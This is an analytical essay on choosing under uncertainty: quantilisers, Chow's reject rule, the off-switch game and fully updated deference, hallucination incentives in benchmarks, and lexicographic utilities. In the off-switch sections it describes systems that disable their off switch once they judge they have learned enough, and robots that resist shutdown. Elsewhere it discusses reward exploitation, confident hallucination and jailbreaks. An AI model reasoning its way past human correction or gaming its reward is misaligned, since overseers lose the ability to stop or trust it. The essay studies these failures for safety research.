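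Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. If the designers wrongly set τ to 2, the corrected scores are 0.80 and 1.20, and the system again prefers the poorly studied treatment. One partial answer is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. If many estimates with σ = 1 have a variance of 1.25, about 0.25 of that must come from real differences between treatments, which gives τ = 0.5. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar 2007 paper, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's used this kind of analysis. This works only if the options are comparable, and an entirely new kind of treatment may not resemble the others.

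Overestimates can accumulate when a system learns a series of decisions from fixed data, such as hospital records. Reinforcement learning often estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the highest estimated value at the next step. If there are ten equally good actions at each of 20 steps, and every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the total overestimate is about 31σ. A system that learns only from fixed data cannot correct the overestimates by trying the overrated actions.

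Designers can make such a system pessimistic by subtracting a margin from each estimate, using a larger margin when there is less data. For the patient with ten bad treatments, a margin of two standard deviations reduces the chance of a wrong treatment from 82% to about 1.3%.

Subtracting an error margin from each option's estimated value gives a guarantee similar to the 2ε bound. If no estimate is off by more than its margin, each option's true value is at least its estimate minus that margin. The system picks the option with the highest guaranteed value. The best option's guaranteed value is at most twice its margin below its true value, so the system loses at most that much by picking another option, even if the other estimates have much larger errors within their own margins.

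This is maxmin expected utility with ranges taken from the data, and it has the same drawback. The system may never choose the best treatment if doctors have rarely used it. Some pessimistic agents ask a human mentor for help, which lets them learn about options they would otherwise avoid. The margins can also be wrong. If doctors gave a drug only to their healthier patients, more records of the same kind would narrow the margin without correcting the bias.

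### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually try to limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour. They learn a reward function from the ratings, then train the model to maximise this reward minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. They hope the reward function will be accurate for outputs like those of the original model.

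Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting a policy's divergence from the original model can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original model produces an output with an error above x with probability 1/x³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 15, with a divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average reward rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.0003. The quality of almost all the outputs is unchanged, so the higher reward brings no real improvement.

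The penalty works much better when the errors have lighter tails. If the probability of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, the same two changes raise the average reward by about 10, but each has a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

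Independence is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The reward has errors with standard deviation 2 for outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1, and no errors for any others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, yet the highest rewards go to overrated outputs in the middle range. Kwa and colleagues say that the true value of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets stronger, but direct calculation gives 1. Either way, stronger selection does not lead to the best outputs.

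Kwa and colleagues also tested open reward models on 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the units of text that a language model handles) and 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards appeared mostly light-tailed, although one test on random sequences was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

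This is good evidence against an easily found exploit in those models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimising small reward models too far reduces true performance. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value would not have that effect, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on it.

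Developers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, but a bound can distort the objective. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward could not fall below a certain level.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a stricter limit on how far a system can depart from trusted behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

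The actions a quantiliser keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them sum to one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If every action's harm is zero or more, the expected harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/q. Suppose the hidden harm from doctors' plans averages 0.002 per patient. The expected harm is then at most 0.02 for a quantiliser that samples from the top 10% of their plans, and at most 0.2 for one that samples from the top 1%.

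Designers can use a quantiliser without knowing what the hidden harm is or whether the errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the policy with a divergence of 0.15 made one-in-a-billion outputs ten million times as likely, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely. Even a factor of 100 may be too much for an irreversible harm. If one in 10,000 human plans would cause a disaster, this quantiliser could have a 1% chance of causing one.

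Carey divides true performance into the explicit reward and an implicit reward that the designers left out. If the implicit reward can only be negative and averages at least −k for human demonstrations, it lowers a quantiliser's performance by at most k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

The guarantee weakens if the implicit reward can also be positive. Suppose half the human plans have an implicit reward of 100 and the other half have −100. The average is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the bad half. If the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, imitating the human demonstrations is the only method that gives any guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or ordinary optimisation.

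Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations for each. The systems had to drive a car out of a valley, make a one-legged robot hop, and play video pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Their explicit rewards were imperfect measures of success, such as how far forward the robot leaned. The quantilisers had better true performance than ordinary optimisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only on hopping, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilisation would be most useful.

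Repeated decisions are another difficulty. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses each of six steps separately, a harmful sequence can become up to a million times as likely as under the trusted policy. Applying the method to whole plans keeps the factor at 10 but requires a trusted distribution over those plans. In comments on a post by the research organisation Forethought, one participant says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. Designers can get the same tenfold bound by drawing ten plans from the trusted policy and choosing the one with the highest score, because ten draws make any plan at most ten times as likely to appear.

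### Whether optimising less hard is still optimising

Shrinkage, pessimism and the divergence penalty change the score but still choose the option that maximises it, as maxmin does. The errors they correct therefore come from one formulation of optimisation, which treats uncertain estimates as true values.

Quantilisation is harder to classify because a quantiliser passes over the highest-scoring action by design. The Forethought commenter contrasts it with risk aversion from diminishing marginal utility, which is compatible with maximising expected utility. But a system that draws ten plans and picks the best is clearly an optimiser with a short, random list of options. Carey's results also show that, when the implicit reward has an upper limit, quantilisation maximises worst-case performance over all implicit rewards consistent with the demonstrations. The designer has solved this optimisation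 problem in advance, so the quantiliser itself need not search for the solution.

The danger remains even without maximisation. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that accepts any output whose score exceeds a threshold, as a satisficing agent might. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of accepted outputs back to what it would be with no selection. The same would happen to a human committee that approved only the highest-scoring proposals, if its scores had such errors.

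## Making refusal to act one of the options

Shrinkage, pessimism and quantilisation change how a system chooses among its actions. A simpler reply to the critics is to add the option of declining to decide. This option has a score like any other, as referral does in the treat-or-refer example.

### Chow's rule

Let c be the score for a right answer, w the score for a wrong one and r the score for declining. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of pc + (1 − p)w. This is higher than r when

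p > (r − w) / (c − w).

With c = 1, w = −20 and r = −0.5, the threshold is 19.5/21, or about 0.929, as before. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied it for machines that read printed characters. They usually write it with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and d for declining. The system then answers only if its probability of error, 1 − p, is below d. In the medical example, a wrong treatment scores 21 less than a right one and referral scores 1.5 less, so d is 1.5/21, or about 0.071.

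If the probabilities are correct, no rule that refers the same number of patients as Chow's makes fewer errors on average. A rule that did worse would treat one patient while referring another with a higher p, and swapping the two would reduce the expected errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and p is 0.99 for 600 of them, 0.95 for 300 and 0.70 for 100.

| Patients referred | Expected wrong treatments | Expected total score |
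|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | −71 |
| The 100 with p = 0.70 | 21 | 409 |
| The 400 with p = 0.95 or less | 6 | 274 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | −500 |

Chow's rule refers only the 100 patients below the threshold. Referring the next 300 would prevent another 15 wrong treatments, but it would also delay treatment for 285 people whose diagnosis was right.

Designers have to choose r, the score for refusing. A fixed r assumes that someone is free to take the case, which may not be true when a whole fleet of driverless cars stops in traffic and requests help at once. Some critics also deny that a refusal with a score is a real halt, since a large enough expected gain can outweigh it. A more basic problem is that the rule uses only p and ignores the evidence behind it.

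### Two patients with the same probability

Suppose the system's diagnosis was right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases like the first patient's, and in 19 of 20 cases like the second's. If the system uses the observed rate as the probability p that its diagnosis is right, p is 0.95 for both patients, so it treats both.

The observed rate may be the wrong number to use. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior gets 9,501/10,002 for the first patient, which is still 0.95, but 20/22, or 0.909, for the second. Chow's rule then refers the second patient, so p can reflect part of the difference between the two patients.

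With a different prior, the system's belief about the true rate for the second patient could be a Beta(19, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 0.95 and carries about as much information as 20 cases. If the only alternative is a referral with a fixed score, a system that maximises expected utility would then treat both patients alike, as in the earlier examples.

The difference should change the choice when the value of some option depends on the true rate. Suppose the system can look up this rate in a national register. For the first patient, the threshold of 0.929 is nearly ten standard deviations below the estimate, so consulting the register would almost certainly not change the decision. For the second patient, there is a 24% chance that the true rate is below the threshold. Switching to referral in those cases would raise the expected score by 0.24, so the system should consult the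 register if the penalty for doing so is smaller than that. The difference also matters if the clinician knows more than the system about patients like the second one, but Chow's rule can account for this only if the designers let r vary between patients.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a rule that depends only on lack of knowledge. The system declines to predict when its expected regret is above a set threshold. Regret is how much worse its prediction does than that of an ideal system that knows the true probabilities but not the outcome. With squared loss, expected regret equals the variance of the system's belief about the true rate, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes. The variance is about 0.000005 for the first patient and 0.0023 for the second, so with a threshold of 0.001 the system would answer for the first patient and decline for the second.

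This rule is unsafe as the only condition for treatment. If 10,000 cases establish that a diagnosis is right half the time, the variance is 0.000025, so the system does not decline. Nobody could give a better forecast than 50% from the same findings, but treating such a patient has an expected score of −9.5. A medical system therefore needs Chow's rule to decide whether treatment is too risky, and something like expected regret to decide whether more knowledge would help. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* separates these two questions by measuring both the total loss on the cases a system accepts and the part of that loss that better knowledge would remove.

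### Deferring because the objective is uncertain

So far the system has been unsure about the patient but sure about the scores. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines a robot that is unsure about the scores themselves. The robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It aims to maximise U, but has only a probability distribution over what U is. It can act at once and bypass the person's off switch, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

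*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. An assistant program must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It treats every value of U between −40 and 60 as equally likely, so booking at once has an expected score of 10. If the program asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user wants the hotel, in which case U averages 30. Otherwise the program doesn't book and scores 0. Asking therefore has an expected score of 18.

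Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse than the alternatives if the person always makes the right decision. It is strictly better whenever the program assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. When acting looks good on average, the advantage of asking is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. In the hotel example, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The advantage shrinks as the program becomes more confident that the action is good. For example, if U lies between −10 and 90, booking scores 40 and asking scores 40.5.

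The person's decision plays the same role here as the blood test in the treat-or-refer example. If the program could not get that decision, its choice would depend only on the mean of U.

The result depends on the person being reliable. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, whatever the hotel is worth to them. The more confident program's expected score is then 39.68 from asking and 40 from booking, so it books without asking. The less confident program still asks, because its expected score is 17.48 from asking and 10 from booking. Neth points out that a noisy channel has the same effect, because a "no" may reach the program as a "yes". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*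 (2025) also finds that, when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers might try to guarantee deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

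Neth's other objection concerns the value of learning. The proof resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which states that free information never lowers the expected score of a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Real systems can only approximate Bayes' rule, because exact updating takes too much computation. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced system would therefore give some probability to its own updating going wrong, and even a small probability can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. Decision rules that are averse to ambiguity can also lead a system to refuse free information. The maxmin system described earlier would refuse a free test for a blood marker, and a similar system could have a reason not to ask its user, so a rule that makes a system more careful about acting can also make it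 less willing to defer.

### When the system has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on an AI alignment website, describes what happens if the robot has other ways to learn. The hotel program could disable its off switch, study the user's past bookings until it knows U, and then decide. If the records reveal U exactly, this plan has an expected score of 18, the same as asking a perfectly reliable user and more than the 17.48 from asking one who errs 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as an important limitation of their model.

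Arbital adds that a system may act on this reasoning before it has learned anything. If it expects to know its objective later, being switched off now would prevent it from using that knowledge. Designers cannot easily solve the problem by making the uncertainty impossible to resolve. If the system can learn nothing about the true objective from human behaviour, it has no reason to think that people will do better than it would, so it will average over the remaining uncertainty and maximise the average.

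The harm this does depends on what the system eventually learns. If its initial distribution includes the true objective and the evidence is good enough, it ends up pursuing what people want. A diagnostic system that stops referring patients because its diagnoses have become reliable is doing what its designers intended. But if the distribution leaves out the true objective, the system may become confident in the closest wrong one, like the learner who became sure that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. It would then treat a person's attempt to switch it off as more evidence to explain with the objectives on its list.

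Arbital's article describes this as the likely case, because nobody knew how to write a distribution that would reliably lead to the right objective. The argument concerns very capable systems and doesn't show how soon a weaker one would learn enough to stop deferring, but it does show that uncertainty about the objective gives only a temporary reason to defer. A maximiser that considers its own judgement better than a person's, even after taking the person's disagreement into account, no longer has a reason to let that person decide.

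### Why an accurate system must sometimes decline

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, even if it declines to answer whenever it might be wrong. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if a group of people assumes it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can prove the solution.

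The simplest version of the proof concerns whether computer programs eventually stop. Suppose the system, A, always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. G then loops forever if A outputs that G stops, and stops at once otherwise.

If A reported that G stops, A would be wrong, so an accurate A never reports this, and G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can follow this proof, but A cannot give the answer without making it false. Retraining A to handle G produces a new system, A′, and someone can write a new program that refers to A′.

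Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to planning, graph search and checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also relax the definition of accuracy so that, if the system reports with probability p that a program stops, the program's true probability of stopping only has to be within 0.25 of p. If a system meets this definition and always finishes running, there is a program that stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system always declines to answer.

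The result depends on a strict definition of human-level reasoning, which a system fails to meet if it misses one provable problem, even if it solves every other problem anyone will ever set. The proof also uses problems that refer to the system itself, whereas a patient's test results do not contain the diagnostic program's code. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

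People can also be in A's position. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer would be false, so if Ann never makes false statements, she must decline. A bystander who trusts her can correctly say that she won't answer "no". So the theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines. It applies to any system that can be written as a program, whether or not the system maximises a score. It is also a mild limit on safety, because the accurate system declines the problem it cannot solve.

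### Why language models guess

Language models often answer when they should decline. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace some of these errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. If a person's birthday follows no pattern and rarely appears in the text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model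 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it declines to answer the other 30, but if it guesses, it averages 76 points and 24 wrong answers.

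Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for declining to answer, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" could score less than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level that the instructions state. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

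p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, which is a slip.) With a penalty of 3, the model that declines still scores 70, while the one that always guesses averages 4.

This is Chow's rule with a score of 0 for declining. The treat-or-refer threshold of 0.929 corresponds to a penalty of 13 points, because a wrong treatment scores 19.5 below referral, which is 13 times the 1.5 that a right one scores above it. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state t because users need different levels of caution. If the penalty is unstated, a model that suits one level will answer too often or too rarely for another, whereas a single model can adjust to stated penalties and do well at every level. They also want existing benchmarks to change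 their grading, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading encourages confident errors, but argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination however models are graded. That can't be true of every possible system, because one that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. A model with limited knowledge must either make errors or leave some questions unanswered, and grading affects which it does.

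Human preferences can have the same effect as exam grading. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model learned from human ratings. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The human raters were biased against doubt too. Models trained on human ratings used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without this training did the reverse.

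### Testing whether models decline

Kalai and colleagues demonstrate an incentive to guess, but they do not test whether it changes what models learn. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by testing 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer as asked. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the question omits the dog's weight. The questions come from 20 data sets and cover six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing facts and unclear intentions. The data sets also include answerable questions, so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

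The researchers made some of the questions themselves by deleting the background facts from mathematics and science problems. Another language model classified each response as abstention or not. Its labels matched human judgement 88% of the time on a sample, so small differences between the tested models' scores mean little.

Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly affected abstention, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions were better at abstaining on some data sets and worse on others.

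Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on, and often invented the missing facts. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

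All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models answer when they shouldn't. The comparisons between versions of the same model are more useful for identifying the cause.

The most informative comparison uses Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate good responses, and the second trains it to favour the responses people prefer. Both improved abstention in most of the situations. The third stage rewards answers that a program has checked as correct, mostly in mathematics and instruction following, and abstention got worse. All three stages adjust the model to improve a numerical objective, so the gains from the first two suggest that optimisation does not in itself prevent models from recognising when to decline.

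The exception was questions with missing facts, on which abstention fell sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few of these questions. That would also be a problem with what developers gave the model to learn from, though nobody has tested the explanation by adding such questions and retraining the model.

### Whether the models can tell

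Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, but some of their results suggest a less severe problem. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. A general instruction describing when to decline also made them abstain more often, without significantly increasing unnecessary refusals. Because an instruction doesn't change a model's parameters, the trained models must already have had some ability to identify questions they should decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones, and proposes a method to make them decline more often.

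Developers can also change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence q along with each answer, and adds a reward based on the Brier score to the usual reward for being right. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the best confidence to report is q = p, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then

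p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an honest confidence. Under the logarithmic loss, however, the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would get 0.

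If a model reports its confidence accurately, the user can apply Chow's rule with any threshold. The model can do this while still maximising a reward, so most of the evidence on language models points to a problem with what developers were optimising, not with optimisation itself. But a better reward improves the model's confidence only on the kinds of question it meets in training. A model that accepts a false premise may report a confidence of 0.97 and answer even when the penalty for an error is 9 points. Graders can correct this only by including questions with false premises, which somebody must first think of.

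## Whether an optimiser can have limits it will not trade away

Under Chow's rule, refusing to act has a fixed score, so a large enough gain from acting can always outweigh it. The treat-or-refer system refers a patient whose diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right. It would treat the same patient if a right treatment scored 10 instead of 1, because treating would then have an expected score of 7. Some critics think certain limits should hold however large the gain, and Sarma argues that no optimiser can have such a limit.

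### Sarma's argument

Sarma begins by distinguishing rules from norms. A rule states what a system may not do, so engineers can write it into code or train it in. A norm, such as not asserting anything without enough evidence, also applies in situations that nobody foresaw, and no finite list of rules can replace it. Her norms cover belief, inquiry, the treatment of other people and care for one's own future. The norms of belief and inquiry matter most at an epistemic boundary, because a system that followed them would stop making claims or keep investigating when its evidence ran out.

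She derives two requirements for a system that norms can govern. The first, incommensurability, means that some boundaries are prohibitions rather than weights that other values can exceed. In her view an infinite penalty does not qualify, because it still enters the calculation of which option is best. The second, apophatic responsiveness, means that an alarm suspends processing when something threatens a boundary. The alarm has to respond to the boundary itself, without comparing expected rewards, and interrupt the process directly, so that the system stops even when continuing has the highest expected value.

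Sarma argues that optimisation rules out both limits that a system will not trade away and the ability to halt. Developers who train a language model on human ratings need a single number to improve, so they put accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety on one scale. If accuracy adds 100 points to the reward, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A system that always picks the highest-scoring output also has no way to halt, because it treats a violation as a low-scoring option and moves on to a better one.

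Sarma explains several failures of language models in this way. When a model agrees with a user's false statement, it trades accuracy for approval, and when it hallucinates, it continues where it should have stopped. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had cited were real, and it confirmed decisions that did not exist. Sarma concludes that people must check every important output themselves. She adds that employers who set tight quotas for this checking turn the checkers into optimisers too.

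### The regress argument

Sarma argues separately that the alarm must be outside the optimising process. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing capacity, so its attention and rules of thumb will sometimes fail, and something has to detect the failure. A monitor that detects the failure by reasoning relies on the same capacity that may have failed. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third to check it, and so on.

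She thinks the regress stops only if the alarm does not reason at all. A person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away without first drawing a conclusion. She compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer if the main program stops sending it a regular signal.

The argument gives a good reason to keep a monitor independent of what it monitors, but it doesn't show that a monitor that reasons is useless. If two monitors each miss 1% of failures, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.01% of failures. Alarms that don't reason can also fail. A person may feel no pain while receiving a lethal dose of radiation, and a watchdog timer detects a program that has frozen but not one that runs on schedule and gives a wrong diagnosis.

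The watchdog's limitation is a problem for Sarma's own proposal. A system has to weigh the evidence to recognise that a claim lacks it, and that is a form of reasoning. An alarm that does not reason can detect only what somebody has already reduced to a simple signal, so it is a rule in her sense. An alarm that could recognise a violated norm in a new situation would have to reason, so the regress would apply to it too. She contrasts a pilot, who feels alarm when the instruments contradict each other, with an autopilot that flies on regardless. But some real autopilots disconnect when their sensors disagree, which takes only a simple comparison of readings.

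### Whether the definition settles the question

Sarma's conclusion applies to what she calls constitutive optimisation, in which maximising an objective determines every change of state and every output, and no control structure exists outside the maximisation. The alarm she requires would be such a structure, so a constitutive optimiser cannot have one. The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows from the definition and does not show which real systems fit it. She accepts that designs which add other components to an optimising core raise a separate question, to be answered for each design.

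The definition fits a language model less well than it fits a program that explicitly compares scores. When a language model writes, it uses fixed parameters to compute probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and a program usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The reward model is normally not used at this stage. Sarma says that a disposition produced by gradient descent is by definition a weighted part of the reward, but a trained network need not calculate the objective it was trained on. It may have learned to refuse whenever it recognises a certain kind of request, without comparing the rewards of refusing and complying.

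Sarma relies on a similar distinction when she defends human agency. To the objection that evolution optimised people too, she replies that it produced creatures that carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Brain mechanisms shaped by selection follow their own logic, so a person can suspend the pursuit of a goal. But a trained network also follows its own logic once training ends. To treat the two cases differently, Sarma would need another difference between evolution and gradient descent, and her reply doesn't provide one.

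None of this shows that trained networks have firm limits. Users can get past a model's refusals with adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). Sarma explains these as cases in which complying scores higher than refusing, but another explanation is that the model fails to recognise a disguised request. Researchers could test this by offering a model increasingly large benefits for an act it clearly recognises as forbidden, and separately disguising the act without offering any benefit. If the benefits worked, the model would have only a strong preference, but if only the disguise worked, it would have a firm limit that it sometimes fails to apply because it doesn't recognise the act.

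Sarma also holds that outside observation can prove that a system lacks the capacity she describes, but never that it has it, because a system that behaves exactly like an agent might only be imitating one. She expects such imitation to break down in new situations, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict. This testable prediction is the part of her case that matters most for safety. If an agent and an imitation stopped in exactly the same situations, the difference between them might affect who can bear responsibility, but it would not change how many patients were harmed.

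### Priorities that no gain can outweigh

An optimiser can rank options by one objective and use a second only to break ties, so it does not have to put all its values on one scale. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because a dictionary likewise orders words by their first letter before considering the second. Sarma replies that the system must at some point stop improving the first objective and turn to the second, and that this point shows how much of the first it will trade. Her reply holds for versions that ignore small differences in the first objective, but a strict ordering has no such point, because the second objective counts only when two options tie exactly on the first.

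*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains what strict priority means for expected utility. The standard theory assumes continuity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner (1954) showed that without this assumption, an agent that satisfies the other axioms still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in order.

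Continuity fails if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. Two numbers are then enough to represent each outcome's utility. A safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary score, and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). The agent chooses the option with the lowest probability of disaster and compares ordinary scores only when those probabilities are equal.

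No single real-valued score can reproduce this ordering. Each probability of disaster would need its own interval of scores to hold the options with different values of u, and these intervals could not overlap. Every interval would then contain a fraction that no other did. But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than fractions, so this is impossible. Sarma's reply therefore fails for strict orderings, where the agent keeps its values on separate scales and still picks the highest-ranked option. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that in a finite decision process with suitable discounting, such an agent has a fixed policy that is best from every starting state, as an ordinary optimiser does.

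Strict priority has serious drawbacks in practice. Suppose the diagnostic system's first objective is to avoid wrong treatments. Referral never causes one, so the system refers every patient whose diagnosis is less than certain, even at p = 0.999999. If the objective also counts deaths caused by the delay, a one-in-a-billion difference in risk overrides any difference in how well patients recover. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the second objective hardly ever matters and the choice depends on small errors in the estimates. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is appropriate, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

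Designers can make the system more useful by letting it treat every risk below, say, one in 10,000 as equal. It will then accept a small risk for a benefit, which is what Sarma objects to. But the tolerance is a fixed limit, so the system will not accept a risk of two in 10,000 for any benefit, however large. Human professionals work with tolerances too. A surgeon who would never knowingly kill a patient still performs operations that carry some risk of death.

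Ordinary weights can reproduce a strict ordering if scores are bounded and differences in risk have a minimum size. Suppose ordinary scores vary by at most 2 points, and any two options with different risks of disaster differ in that risk by at least one in 1,000. With a penalty above 2,000 for disaster, the safer option always scores higher. If new options can differ in risk by as little as one in a million, the penalty has to exceed two million. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses bounded scores and strict gaps between weights to rank obedience to commands and access to the off switch above ordinary usefulness.

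Bounded scores also change Sarma's own example. If user satisfaction can never be worth more than 99 points, it can't outweigh a certain loss of accuracy worth 100, but it can outweigh a small risk of that loss. A 5% chance of losing accuracy lowers the expected score by only 5 points, so the system would accept that risk for 10 points of satisfaction.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies strict priority to shutdown, starting from results by Thornley. A robot that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and a robot with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. A robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

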